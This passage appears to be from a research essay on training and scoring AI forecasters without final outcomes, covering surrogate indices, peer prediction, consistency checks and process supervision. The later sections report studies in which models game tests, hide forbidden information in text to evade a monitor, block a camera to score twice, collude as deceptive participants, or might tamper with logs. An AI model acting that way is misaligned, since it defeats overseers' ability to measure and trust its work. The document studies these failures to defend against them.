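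A speaker at a cardiology meeting, whose talk is summarised in *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium*, concluded that a marker can predict who will die without being a good surrogate. He suggested treating a change in a marker as evidence that a benefit is more likely, rather than as a precise substitute for the outcome.

### Combining several early measures

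A single indicator can miss some of the ways a treatment affects the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs data from older cases, to show how the early measures relate to the outcome, and from a new experiment, to show how the treatment changes those measures.

For the transit line, an analyst could start with older lines whose tenth-year ridership is on record. She might find that each extra daily rider in the first year goes with 0.6 extra riders in the tenth, and that each new home near a station goes with another 1.5. If more frequent trains add 2,000 riders and 400 homes in the first year, their predicted effect on the tenth year is

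0.6 × 2,000 + 1.5 × 400 = 1,800 riders a day.

This estimate is correct on average under three assumptions. First, lines with and without the extra trains must not differ systematically in any other way, which random assignment would ensure. Second, the two early measures together must meet Prentice's condition. Third, the same early figures must predict the same later ridership on new lines as on old ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

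Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial there had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. They tried to estimate this effect from only the early Riverside results, using 13,725 people in three other parts of California as the older cases. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

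| Early data used | Surrogate index (percentage points) | Naive estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. The naive estimate was almost double the true figure because the programme's benefits later faded. Using the same six quarters of data, the index also predicted a gain of $239 in average quarterly earnings, and the true gain was $249.

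This is a good result, but the task was easier than forecasting the tenth year of a transit line. The outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so it included the first six. The number of quarters needed was also clear only in hindsight, since one quarter of data gave an estimate far too low. Comparability failed a statistical test at six quarters, although the error was only about one percentage point. Without the assumption that Prentice's condition held, the data showed only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

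The index has also done well over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and found that an index based on 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured 63-day effect about 95% of the time. However, the index missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. The high agreement may partly reflect experiments in which neither measure found a clear effect.

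Two problems with older cases could make the index too optimistic about transit. First, a growing city has high ridership in both the first year and the tenth, so the record exaggerates how much a busy first year by itself contributes to later ridership. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this kind of hidden common cause can make an index inaccurate even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. Second, cities may respond to a successful opening by adding stations and feeder buses. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) warns that an index will attribute the benefits of such later investments to the early success, and so predict too large an effect for a new treatment that may not attract them.

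### Training each forecast on the next one

A model can also use early information, such as the first-year figure, to update its probability that the line will carry 40,000 riders in its tenth year. Temporal-difference learning uses this new forecast as a target for the previous one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather every day. If on Monday he forecasts a 50% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday he forecasts 75%, the method raises the forecasts he would make on days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

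The rule is

new estimate = old estimate + step × (next estimate − old estimate).

With a step size of 0.1, a forecast of 0.60 followed by one of 0.70 moves to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61. The last forecast before the resolution moves towards the outcome, which is 1 or 0.

Temporal-difference learning can learn from a ten-year question every year, and its targets depend less on luck than final outcomes do. Sutton illustrates the second advantage with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game she reaches a position she has never seen before, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. Learning from the outcome would treat the new position as a winning one. Temporal-difference learning gives it a 10% chance of winning, which is more accurate because her luck came later and is not evidence about the new position.

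In Sutton's experiments on a simple random process, temporal-difference methods made better predictions than learning from outcomes alone. When the methods were trained on the data only once, the best version also used part of each change in the forecast to correct older forecasts. If training adjusts each forecast only towards the next one, a surprise in the tenth year corrects the ninth-year forecast, and the correction takes further rounds of training to reach the forecast made on opening day. A developer who has stored all the forecasts can avoid this delay by working backwards from the outcome.

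The method also passes any bias in later forecasts on to earlier ones. If the true chance is 0.6 but next year's forecasts average 0.7, this year's forecast p changes on average by 0.1 × (0.7 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 0.7. This year's forecast ends up with the whole error, which only real outcomes can remove.

Another of Sutton's examples has the same problem as the free rides. It is a game in which the player usually loses from the bad position but always wins after reaching it from the new one. The method still marks the new position as bad, because it assumes that the later position contains everything relevant to the outcome. A forecaster who looked only at first-year ridership would similarly misjudge a free line, but one who also knew about the fares could avoid the error.

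A later forecast is a better training target only if the forecaster uses new information well. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that giving small language models the full sequence of news about a question, rather than just the latest item, did not consistently improve their updates. The models often changed their forecasts in response to minor developments when human forecasters had not changed theirs. Training earlier forecasts to match updates like these would teach the model to overreact in the same way.

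### Early rewards for language models

Developers have begun to use early indicators to train AI agents on long tasks. An agent fixing a software bug may take dozens of steps before a program can test the result. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a model instead scores the unfinished attempt against a checklist, which might include whether the agent has reproduced the bug or found the faulty code. Another model writes the checklist for each training task by comparing earlier attempts that passed the final tests with ones that failed.

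Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these early scores. It solved an average of 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on the results of finished attempts, and its training used 52.7% less text. But when the team compared pairs of attempts, the early scores agreed with the final test results only about 60–65% of the time. An indicator can apparently be wrong quite often and still be useful for training, perhaps because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons, although a consistent bias would not.

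The checklists depended on outcomes that were already available. The team adjusted each item's weight to match past test results, much as the surrogate index does, and this raised agreement on new pairs from 66% to 73%. Doing the same for advice about ten-year consequences would require past cases whose ten-year outcomes are already known.

Yao and colleagues also tested OpenHands Critic, an existing model trained by temporal-difference learning to predict whether an attempt will succeed. When it chose among eight attempts by a different agent, Nemotron 3 Ultra, its choices succeeded 58–60% of the time, depending on how much of each attempt it received, compared with 58.6% for random choice. The team attributes such weak results to changes in the agent and the software around it, which would be a failure of comparability.

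*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for testing agents. A predictor monitors the agent's work, stops the run once it can predict the result with high confidence, and records that prediction as the agent's score. This saves time, but any bias in the predictor becomes part of the benchmark.

A model can also notice an early warning without acting on it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had language models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In some runs, customers who received short deliveries gradually reduced their later orders. In 69 of 323 such runs, the models wrote that the falling orders were connected to their own short deliveries, but they protected all their customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those 69. Only three of the 16 models tested on the full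 benchmark earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

### Showing the judge what happened first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed using early consequences as evidence for a judge instead of turning them directly into a score. The developer carries out the model's suggested action and shows the judge what happens in the short term. The judge then predicts the long-term consequences and rates the action by how good they would be. Unlike simulated hindsight ratings, these ratings draw on events that really happened.

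In the transit case, a judge could rate the model's advice a year after the line opens. She would know the ridership figure and also whether rides had been free, a new office district had opened nearby or the trains were often late. She could consider anything she noticed, while a fixed formula would leave out whatever its designer had not thought to measure. She would still have to predict the remaining nine years, so the model could learn long-term planning only as well as she could judge it. Christiano accepts this limit and suggests improving the judge's reasoning by other means.

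Comparing options is also difficult because the city can usually try only one. Christiano prefers asking judges to compare two actions, because people find it hard to rate single actions consistently. But if the city builds the line, the judge will see its first year and have to guess how a busway's first year would have gone. Guessing makes the comparison noisier, and could bias it if she tends to imagine the rejected option as better or worse than it would have been.

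### How optimisation breaks the link

An indicator that worked well in the past can stop working once a model learns to raise it. On past lines, cities may have attracted first-year riders mainly by providing good service. If each million dollars spent on service adds 300 riders in the first year and 200 in the tenth, past data will show two added riders in the tenth year for every three in the first. A model searching for the cheapest way to fill trains in the first year could then choose free rides, which add 900 riders per million dollars that year but none in the tenth.

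| Use of $10 million | Extra riders in first year | Tenth-year gain predicted from first year | True tenth-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Free rides | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

A model rewarded for first-year ridership would recommend free rides. The old data were accurate, but they came from cities that were not trying to maximise this indicator. Optimisation selects whatever raises the indicator most easily, including methods that do nothing for the outcome or harm it.

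Online companies have often met this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant described a company that finds that use of its product after seven days correlates with use after 60 days. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises seven-day use in a way that breaks the correlation.

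The experts thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but they knew of cases where they did. Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Such reversals seem to be more common when a change affects the quality of content. This is worrying for anyone training a model to give good advice, because an answer can also appeal to people at first and disappoint them later.

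In early attempts to train a model for their simulated wholesaler, Bansal and colleagues found that optimising proxies for how well it restocked single items raised its daily scores but lowered its result over 90 days. The simulation also shows how a model's own actions can distort an indicator. When shelves are empty, sales records do not show what customers would have bought, so a model that orders too little may underestimate demand.

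### What checks against full outcomes can repair

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies cannot validate an index of early measures without running at least some experiments to the end. Even a few long experiments can show whether the index leads to bad decisions. Estimating its weights from experiments alone requires more long experiments, at least one for each measure.

A check can also show which measure is missing. If lines that began with free rides keep falling short in later years, the city can count paying and non-paying passengers separately. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. Clickbait attracts clicks without creating interest in the product, so an index that also includes time spent on the seller's website is harder to inflate than one based on clicks alone.

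Athey and colleagues recommend testing an index against intermediate outcomes it does not include, which provides a partial check before the final outcome is known. A city could check whether first-year figures correctly predict the third and fifth years. Success would not prove that they predict the tenth, but failure would be a reason to stop using them. This check would have revealed the effect of the free rides as soon as passengers left.

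Full checks come late, however. A ten-year result about a long-retired model can correct a mistake that its successors share, such as giving too much weight to busy openings, but not a trick the newest model has just learned. Checks on the wrong sample can also mislead. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually end obviously harmful experiments early, so they learn more from long-term data about changes that looked good than about changes that looked bad. Similarly, a city that closed every line after a poor first year would never learn how many would have recovered.

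## Scoring answers against one another without an outcome

Even an early indicator such as first-year ridership is available only after the city has built the line. A developer can score a model's forecast on the day the model makes it by comparing it with the same model's answers to related questions, or with answers to the same question from people or other models.

### Selling both sides of a bet

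Suppose the model gives a 0.6 chance that the line will carry 40,000 riders a day in its tenth year and, when asked separately, a 0.5 chance that it will not. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 if it wins, a trader who sells the model both bets collects 1.10. Exactly one of the bets must win, so she pays out 1 and gains 0.10 whatever happens.

The best available forecast obeys the rules of probability, so at least one of the model's answers must differ from it. The gap also sets a minimum for the error, which can be calculated without counting any riders. The two errors add up to 0.10, and the average of their squares is smallest when each is 0.05, so that average is at least 0.0025.

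Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn such gaps into a score. Their imaginary trader can move each of the model's probabilities. Moving one from q to p earns her ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not, and the score is the largest profit she can guarantee. If the model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the score is

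−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

In the transit example, she moves the probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.45 and guarantees herself a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches that level. If the model had answered 0.89 and 0.01, the gap would again be 0.10, but the score would be about 0.057. The logarithm penalises gaps near 0 and 1 more heavily because ten points there can turn a one-in-a-hundred chance into one in nine.

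### Which inconsistencies predict errors

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models against ten rules of probability. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 written from news articles. All the questions had since resolved, so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

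| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
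| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same multiplication for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) is the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by P(B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, the models' error rates on the knowledge test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so consistency was a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than MMLU. However, the sample of forecasters was small. Stronger models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the consistency score may be much less useful for choosing between two models of similar ability.

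A model can pass many of these checks with no information about the events. If it answers 50% to every question, it satisfies seven of the ten rules. It breaks only the rule about B without A and the two multiplication rules. These three rules had the highest correlations on the news questions. A model that treated every event as a separate coin toss, and so gave any two events a 25% chance of both happening, could pass all ten.

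Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, worked out the trader's best prices, and used those prices in place of the model's answers. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably on the others. They were also not reliably more accurate, which is unsurprising because the adjustment adds no evidence about the world. For example, if the best available forecast for the transit line is 0.3, moving from 0.6 to 0.55 leaves most of the error in place.

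Training can also make answers more consistent without targeting consistency. After Chandak and colleagues trained their model on news questions, its answers to questions about events up to 2028 became 44% more consistent by the trader's score. They improved by 19% on a second measure, which compares them with the answers of a forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts the results. This mildly supports the idea that training on resolved questions also helps with questions about the more distant future, but nobody can yet score those answers for accuracy.

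### Paying one report for predicting another

A model's answers can be entirely consistent with one another and still be wrong about the whole subject, so it makes sense to compare them with other models' answers. But paying forecasters only for agreeing discourages anyone with unusual evidence from reporting it.

Suppose two analysts, Maya and Tom, study the transit line separately, and each finds either favourable or unfavourable evidence. In past projects, an analyst found favourable evidence 25% of the time, rising to 40% when the other analyst also found it and falling to 20% when the other did not. If Maya finds favourable evidence and the city pays her for matching Tom's report, she does better by lying, because Tom will probably report "unfavourable".

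Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution in 2005, called peer prediction. The city uses Maya's report to forecast Tom's, and pays her according to the Brier score of that forecast. If she reports "favourable", the city gives a 0.4 chance that Tom will too. If she reports "unfavourable", it gives 0.2. When Maya has found favourable evidence and Tom is honest, her average score is

honest: 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

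lying: 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.28.

Lower is better, so she should tell the truth. The same is true when she has found unfavourable evidence, where honesty averages 0.16 and lying 0.20. The same calculation applies to Tom, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by lying while the other is honest. This assumes that the city and both analysts know the same percentages, that the analysts care only about the payment, and that they do not coordinate.

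Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both analysts always report "unfavourable" without looking at any evidence, each scores 0.2² = 0.04 every time. Lower scores are better, so both do better than honest analysts, who average 0.18. Neither would gain by switching to "favourable", which would score 0.16.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require the city to know the percentages. Everyone in a large group gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn a separate reward. If Maya has found favourable evidence, she expects 40% of the group to report the same. She also expects the group's average prediction to be lower, because those with favourable evidence will predict 40% and the rest 20%:

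0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%.

Her honest answer is therefore the one she expects to be surprisingly common. The argument still assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs.

### Forecasting what good forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use a simpler rule. An organiser chooses forecasters with good records, splits them into two separate teams, and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess about its median is also her best guess about the truth.

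In June 2021 they tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second could win the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third could win them only by lottery. The errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better.

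| Group | Median error | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | 41 |
| Prizes for closeness to the panel | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 |

Forecasters paid for matching the panel did about as well as those paid for accuracy (p = 0.40), and clearly better than the lottery group. On a measure that scored each forecast's full range as well as its midpoint, the accuracy group did slightly better, at −0.61 compared with −0.51 (lower is better).

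This is a good result for a method that never showed its participants an outcome. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, and the outcomes were known within four weeks. The experiment did not test a closed group whose members all knew that nobody would ever check their forecasts.

A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately, so that they would not treat a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic was already severe. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on recommendations that look sound in hindsight. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the prizes rewarded it.

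Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people could also converge on a lazy answer. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these is an equilibrium. Karger and colleagues reply that if everyone knows one participant always does the serious modelling, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. But this depends on the rule that all three must match to win. When prizes depend on the other team's median, one diligent member in a team of twelve would hardly move it, and the others could still do well by answering zero. The organisers therefore also suggest asking outside judges to rate the forecasters' reasoning and keeping team membership secret.

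A forecaster may also have evidence that she thinks the other team lacks, in which case she should leave it out of her forecast. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation would not apply to 50 copies of one language model, which would probably all run similar searches and miss the same article.

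In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a later proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios. They say the gains may be limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

An organiser can let each forecaster see the earlier forecasts instead of keeping the forecasters separate. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) design a market in which traders arrive one at a time and state a probability. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each trade. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome, and most traders earn money according to how much closer they moved the market's forecast to it. The last trader can use everyone's evidence, so her forecast should be the best substitute available.

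Settling each trade against the next forecast would invite manipulation. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a trader whose evidence supports a probability of 0.49, but who could pretend it supports 0.99. The next trader has almost no evidence and would believe her. She would score −0.693 if she were honest and about −0.055 if she lied, because the logarithmic score is higher when forecasts agree confidently than when they agree with uncertainty.

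The solution is to put enough traders with independent evidence between her and the final forecast that her lie has little effect on it. Each of these traders multiplies the bound on her influence by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.9, 22 traders reduce the bound to a tenth. The organiser can pay traders too close to the end a flat fee, or give the last places to trusted people. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that traders are rational, start with the same beliefs, and have separate evidence that is always at least somewhat informative.

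Everyone repeating the opening price is still an equilibrium. But then nobody after the first trader improves on the previous forecast, so traders whose pay depends on the final forecast earn nothing. This equilibrium therefore pays less than the honest one, which fixes the worst problem in Maya and Tom's case.

There is little evidence from real markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. As the survey rightly argues, this does not support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets. The survey also warns that a market without outcomes resembles a bubble, since its prices are not tied to anything outside the market.

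### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is

ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before).

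An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what the others wrote. If all participants give the same empty answer and the expert expects this, reading one copy doesn't improve the prediction, so the reward is zero. But an expert that kept assuming honesty would be easy to exploit. With Maya and Tom's percentages, honest reports would earn an average of about 0.019, while always reporting "favourable" would earn ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47.

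To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and the training did not rely on known correct answers. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, only one of the four participants was instructed to deceive, so most of the answers on which the scores depended were honest.

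In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores penalised one deceiver out of four, but favoured deception when two or three of the four were deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, but mixed when deceivers outnumbered honest participants three to one. The researchers describe protection against collusion as an open problem.

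Qiu and colleagues explain that the weaker expert did better because it depends on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage, while a capable expert can work out much of the answer itself. In a separate test of how well scores matched correctness, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct ratings from the larger model had a correlation of 0.24. A developer who chose the wrong expert could therefore train a model to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suggest comparing experts on questions with known answers. For ten-year forecasts, those would have to be easier or shorter-term questions, so an expert chosen this way might not suit the forecasts.

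The results also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across categories of mathematics questions, 0.75 for physics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. An argument about a city's future probably has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics, so these results give little reason to trust the method with the transit line.

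### When models make the same mistakes

A simpler use of a second model is to find answers that may be wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model read an answer and measure how low a probability it assigns to the words. The score is how often this measure ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, the measure scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, the two scored 0.62 and 0.58. Comparing the two models' final answers scored 0.90 on those problems, but the second model had to solve each one itself.

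On MMLU, the second model did not need to be much stronger than the first. One of the best results, 0.90, came from two models of about the same size from different developers. On trivia questions, one such pair scored only 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share, which can lead the second model to repeat a confident error instead of exposing it.

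Qiu and colleagues handle differences between models by using a large and varied group. They prove that honesty remains nearly optimal even when starting beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and experts, all drawn independently from the same population. Suppose that reading one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of about 2.7, and that starting beliefs differ by no more than the same factor. For a question with four possible answers, their formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the gain from lying stays below 0.1. Fewer may be enough, and their experiments used far fewer. But models trained on much the same text are not independent draws, however many of them a developer uses. The same problem arises in safety assessments when several reassuring results depend on one piece of evidence.

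Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. If one model gives the transit line a 0.8 chance and another gives 0.4, at least one must be far from the best forecast their shared evidence supports, and the council has good reason to pay for a closer look. If ten models all give 0.8, the evidence may be strong, or the models may all have been trained on the same decades of optimistic ridership forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, a model that corrected for this optimism and answered 0.5 would receive the lowest score in the group, and it would keep that score until someone counted the riders.

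## Grading the reasoning instead of the result

Mutual scoring penalises a model if it is the only one to correct for the optimism of past forecasts, but a judge who reads its reasoning can see why it disagrees with the others and reward it the same day. This is process-based supervision, which rewards the steps of the work instead of the result.

### Two rewards for one report

Suppose a careful model looks up comparable transit lines, cuts the consultants' forecast of 60,000 riders by a third and gives a 0.5 chance of reaching 40,000. A careless model accepts the consultants' figure and answers 0.8. If the true chance is 0.5, a reward based on ridership in the tenth year will be higher for the careless model half the time. The reward also covers the whole report, so it can't be used to tell which step went wrong.

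A judge could give a process-based reward today, with separate marks for the choice of comparison cases, the demand model (which turns fares, travel times and population into riders) and the treatment of uncertainty. The careless model would lose marks for ignoring the record. But if the judge doesn't know that the record matters, she may give both reports full marks, and nothing in the training will correct her.

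In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the general case for process-based supervision, writing for Ought, a research organisation that built an AI research assistant. They point out that people often trust a result because they understand how someone produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

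Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that supervising the process would help with work whose outcomes developers can rarely collect, such as policy advice, forecasts over several decades and research on AI safety. They expect developers who rely on outcomes to get models that are better at persuading people in short conversations than at predicting consequences 30 years ahead. They also expect capable systems to raise whatever outcome measure developers use, tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the job. They concede that outcome-based training has usually worked better, because training a whole system on its final score almost always improves that score.

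Paul Christiano illustrates the choice with a model that writes code for a business. The owner can read the code, ask the model to explain its decisions and judge the work without running it. Or she can run the code, monitor the servers and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code catches mistakes that reading misses, so Christiano fears that companies will often feel pressure to do it. But it also rewards a model for altering logs or faking user reports. If the owner discovers the tampering months later and trains the model not to repeat it, the model may learn either to be honest or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover within months. Waiting ten years would expose more tampering, but the model could still learn to tamper in ways that stay hidden for longer than that.

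One objection is that companies would take tampering seriously because it would cost them money. Christiano replies that a company can usually train away any problem common enough to affect its profits. He worries about that quick fix because it may only teach the model to hide the problem better.

### Marking each step

Much of the early research on process supervision used mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained models on school word problems and found that rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as rewarding steps, but more of the reasoning behind those answers was faulty. Their best methods reduced the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%.

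In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in math solutions. The model estimates the chance that each step is right and multiplies those chances to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, but if one step falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25. On competition problems, the solutions this model selected from many attempts were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

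Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers automated it. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes that step's score. This method requires a known answer, so it cannot score the steps of a ten-year forecast.

A line of algebra is right or wrong regardless of what follows it, but few steps in a ridership forecast are like that. The careful model could reduce the consultants' forecast of 60,000 riders by the typical shortfall of the twelve past projects of similar size, of all 164 projects in the database, or of only those with forecasts made since 2000. The results would be roughly 40,000, 45,000 and 47,000 riders, respectively. An expert could defend any of these choices, so a judge cannot mark one as correct, even though the choice largely determines the answer to the council's question.

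### Approving a step before anyone sees its result

A model can still game the marks for each step if training adds them up. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that achieve little separately. In *MONA* (short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove the incentive for such hacks without having to detect them.

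Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each action to maximise

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA trains it to maximise

reward now + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing the consequences. Training therefore looks only one step ahead, and the foresight comes from the overseer.

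Suppose an agent designs a survey to count the line's riders and then plans the buses that feed the line. A survey that counts each passenger once earns 0.9 from the overseer, and the bus plan then earns 0.5. A survey that counts passengers twice when they change trains earns 0.7, but any bus plan that follows it earns 1. Ordinary training favours the double-counting survey because the total reward is 1.7 rather than 1.4. MONA compares only the survey scores, 0.7 and 0.9, so it favours the accurate survey, even if the overseer never realises that the other was meant to raise the bus plan's score.

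Farquhar and colleagues tested both methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for each. In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that a trivial program could pass them. With MONA, Gemini earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

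In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training avoided these penalties but scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had hidden the information in the tone of its rewritten applications. It described a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but described an otherwise identical English teacher's margin as extremely low. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

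The third environment is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the team's released data, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

MONA does not prevent a model from misleading the overseer within a single action. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints stored answers. A ten-year forecast delivered as one report is also a single action, so MONA would not reduce the incentive to write persuasively. MONA helps when an agent works over many steps and can influence how people later measure its work.

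MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Giving up such moves makes more sense where measurements are unreliable, because a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may only exploit an error in the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for far more capable ones.

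The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, the hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, because traders might notice the signal and correctly forecast a high reward. Training the model on those prices would then reinforce its use of the signal. The hindsight ratings that Liang's team used to reduce flattery carry a similar risk in tasks with many steps.

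When constant human approval is impractical, a developer might train a model to supply it. Heath trained two classifiers to predict intended and cheating behaviour in the camera task, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps instead of about a million, so the agent may have needed more training.

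### Rubrics for forecasters

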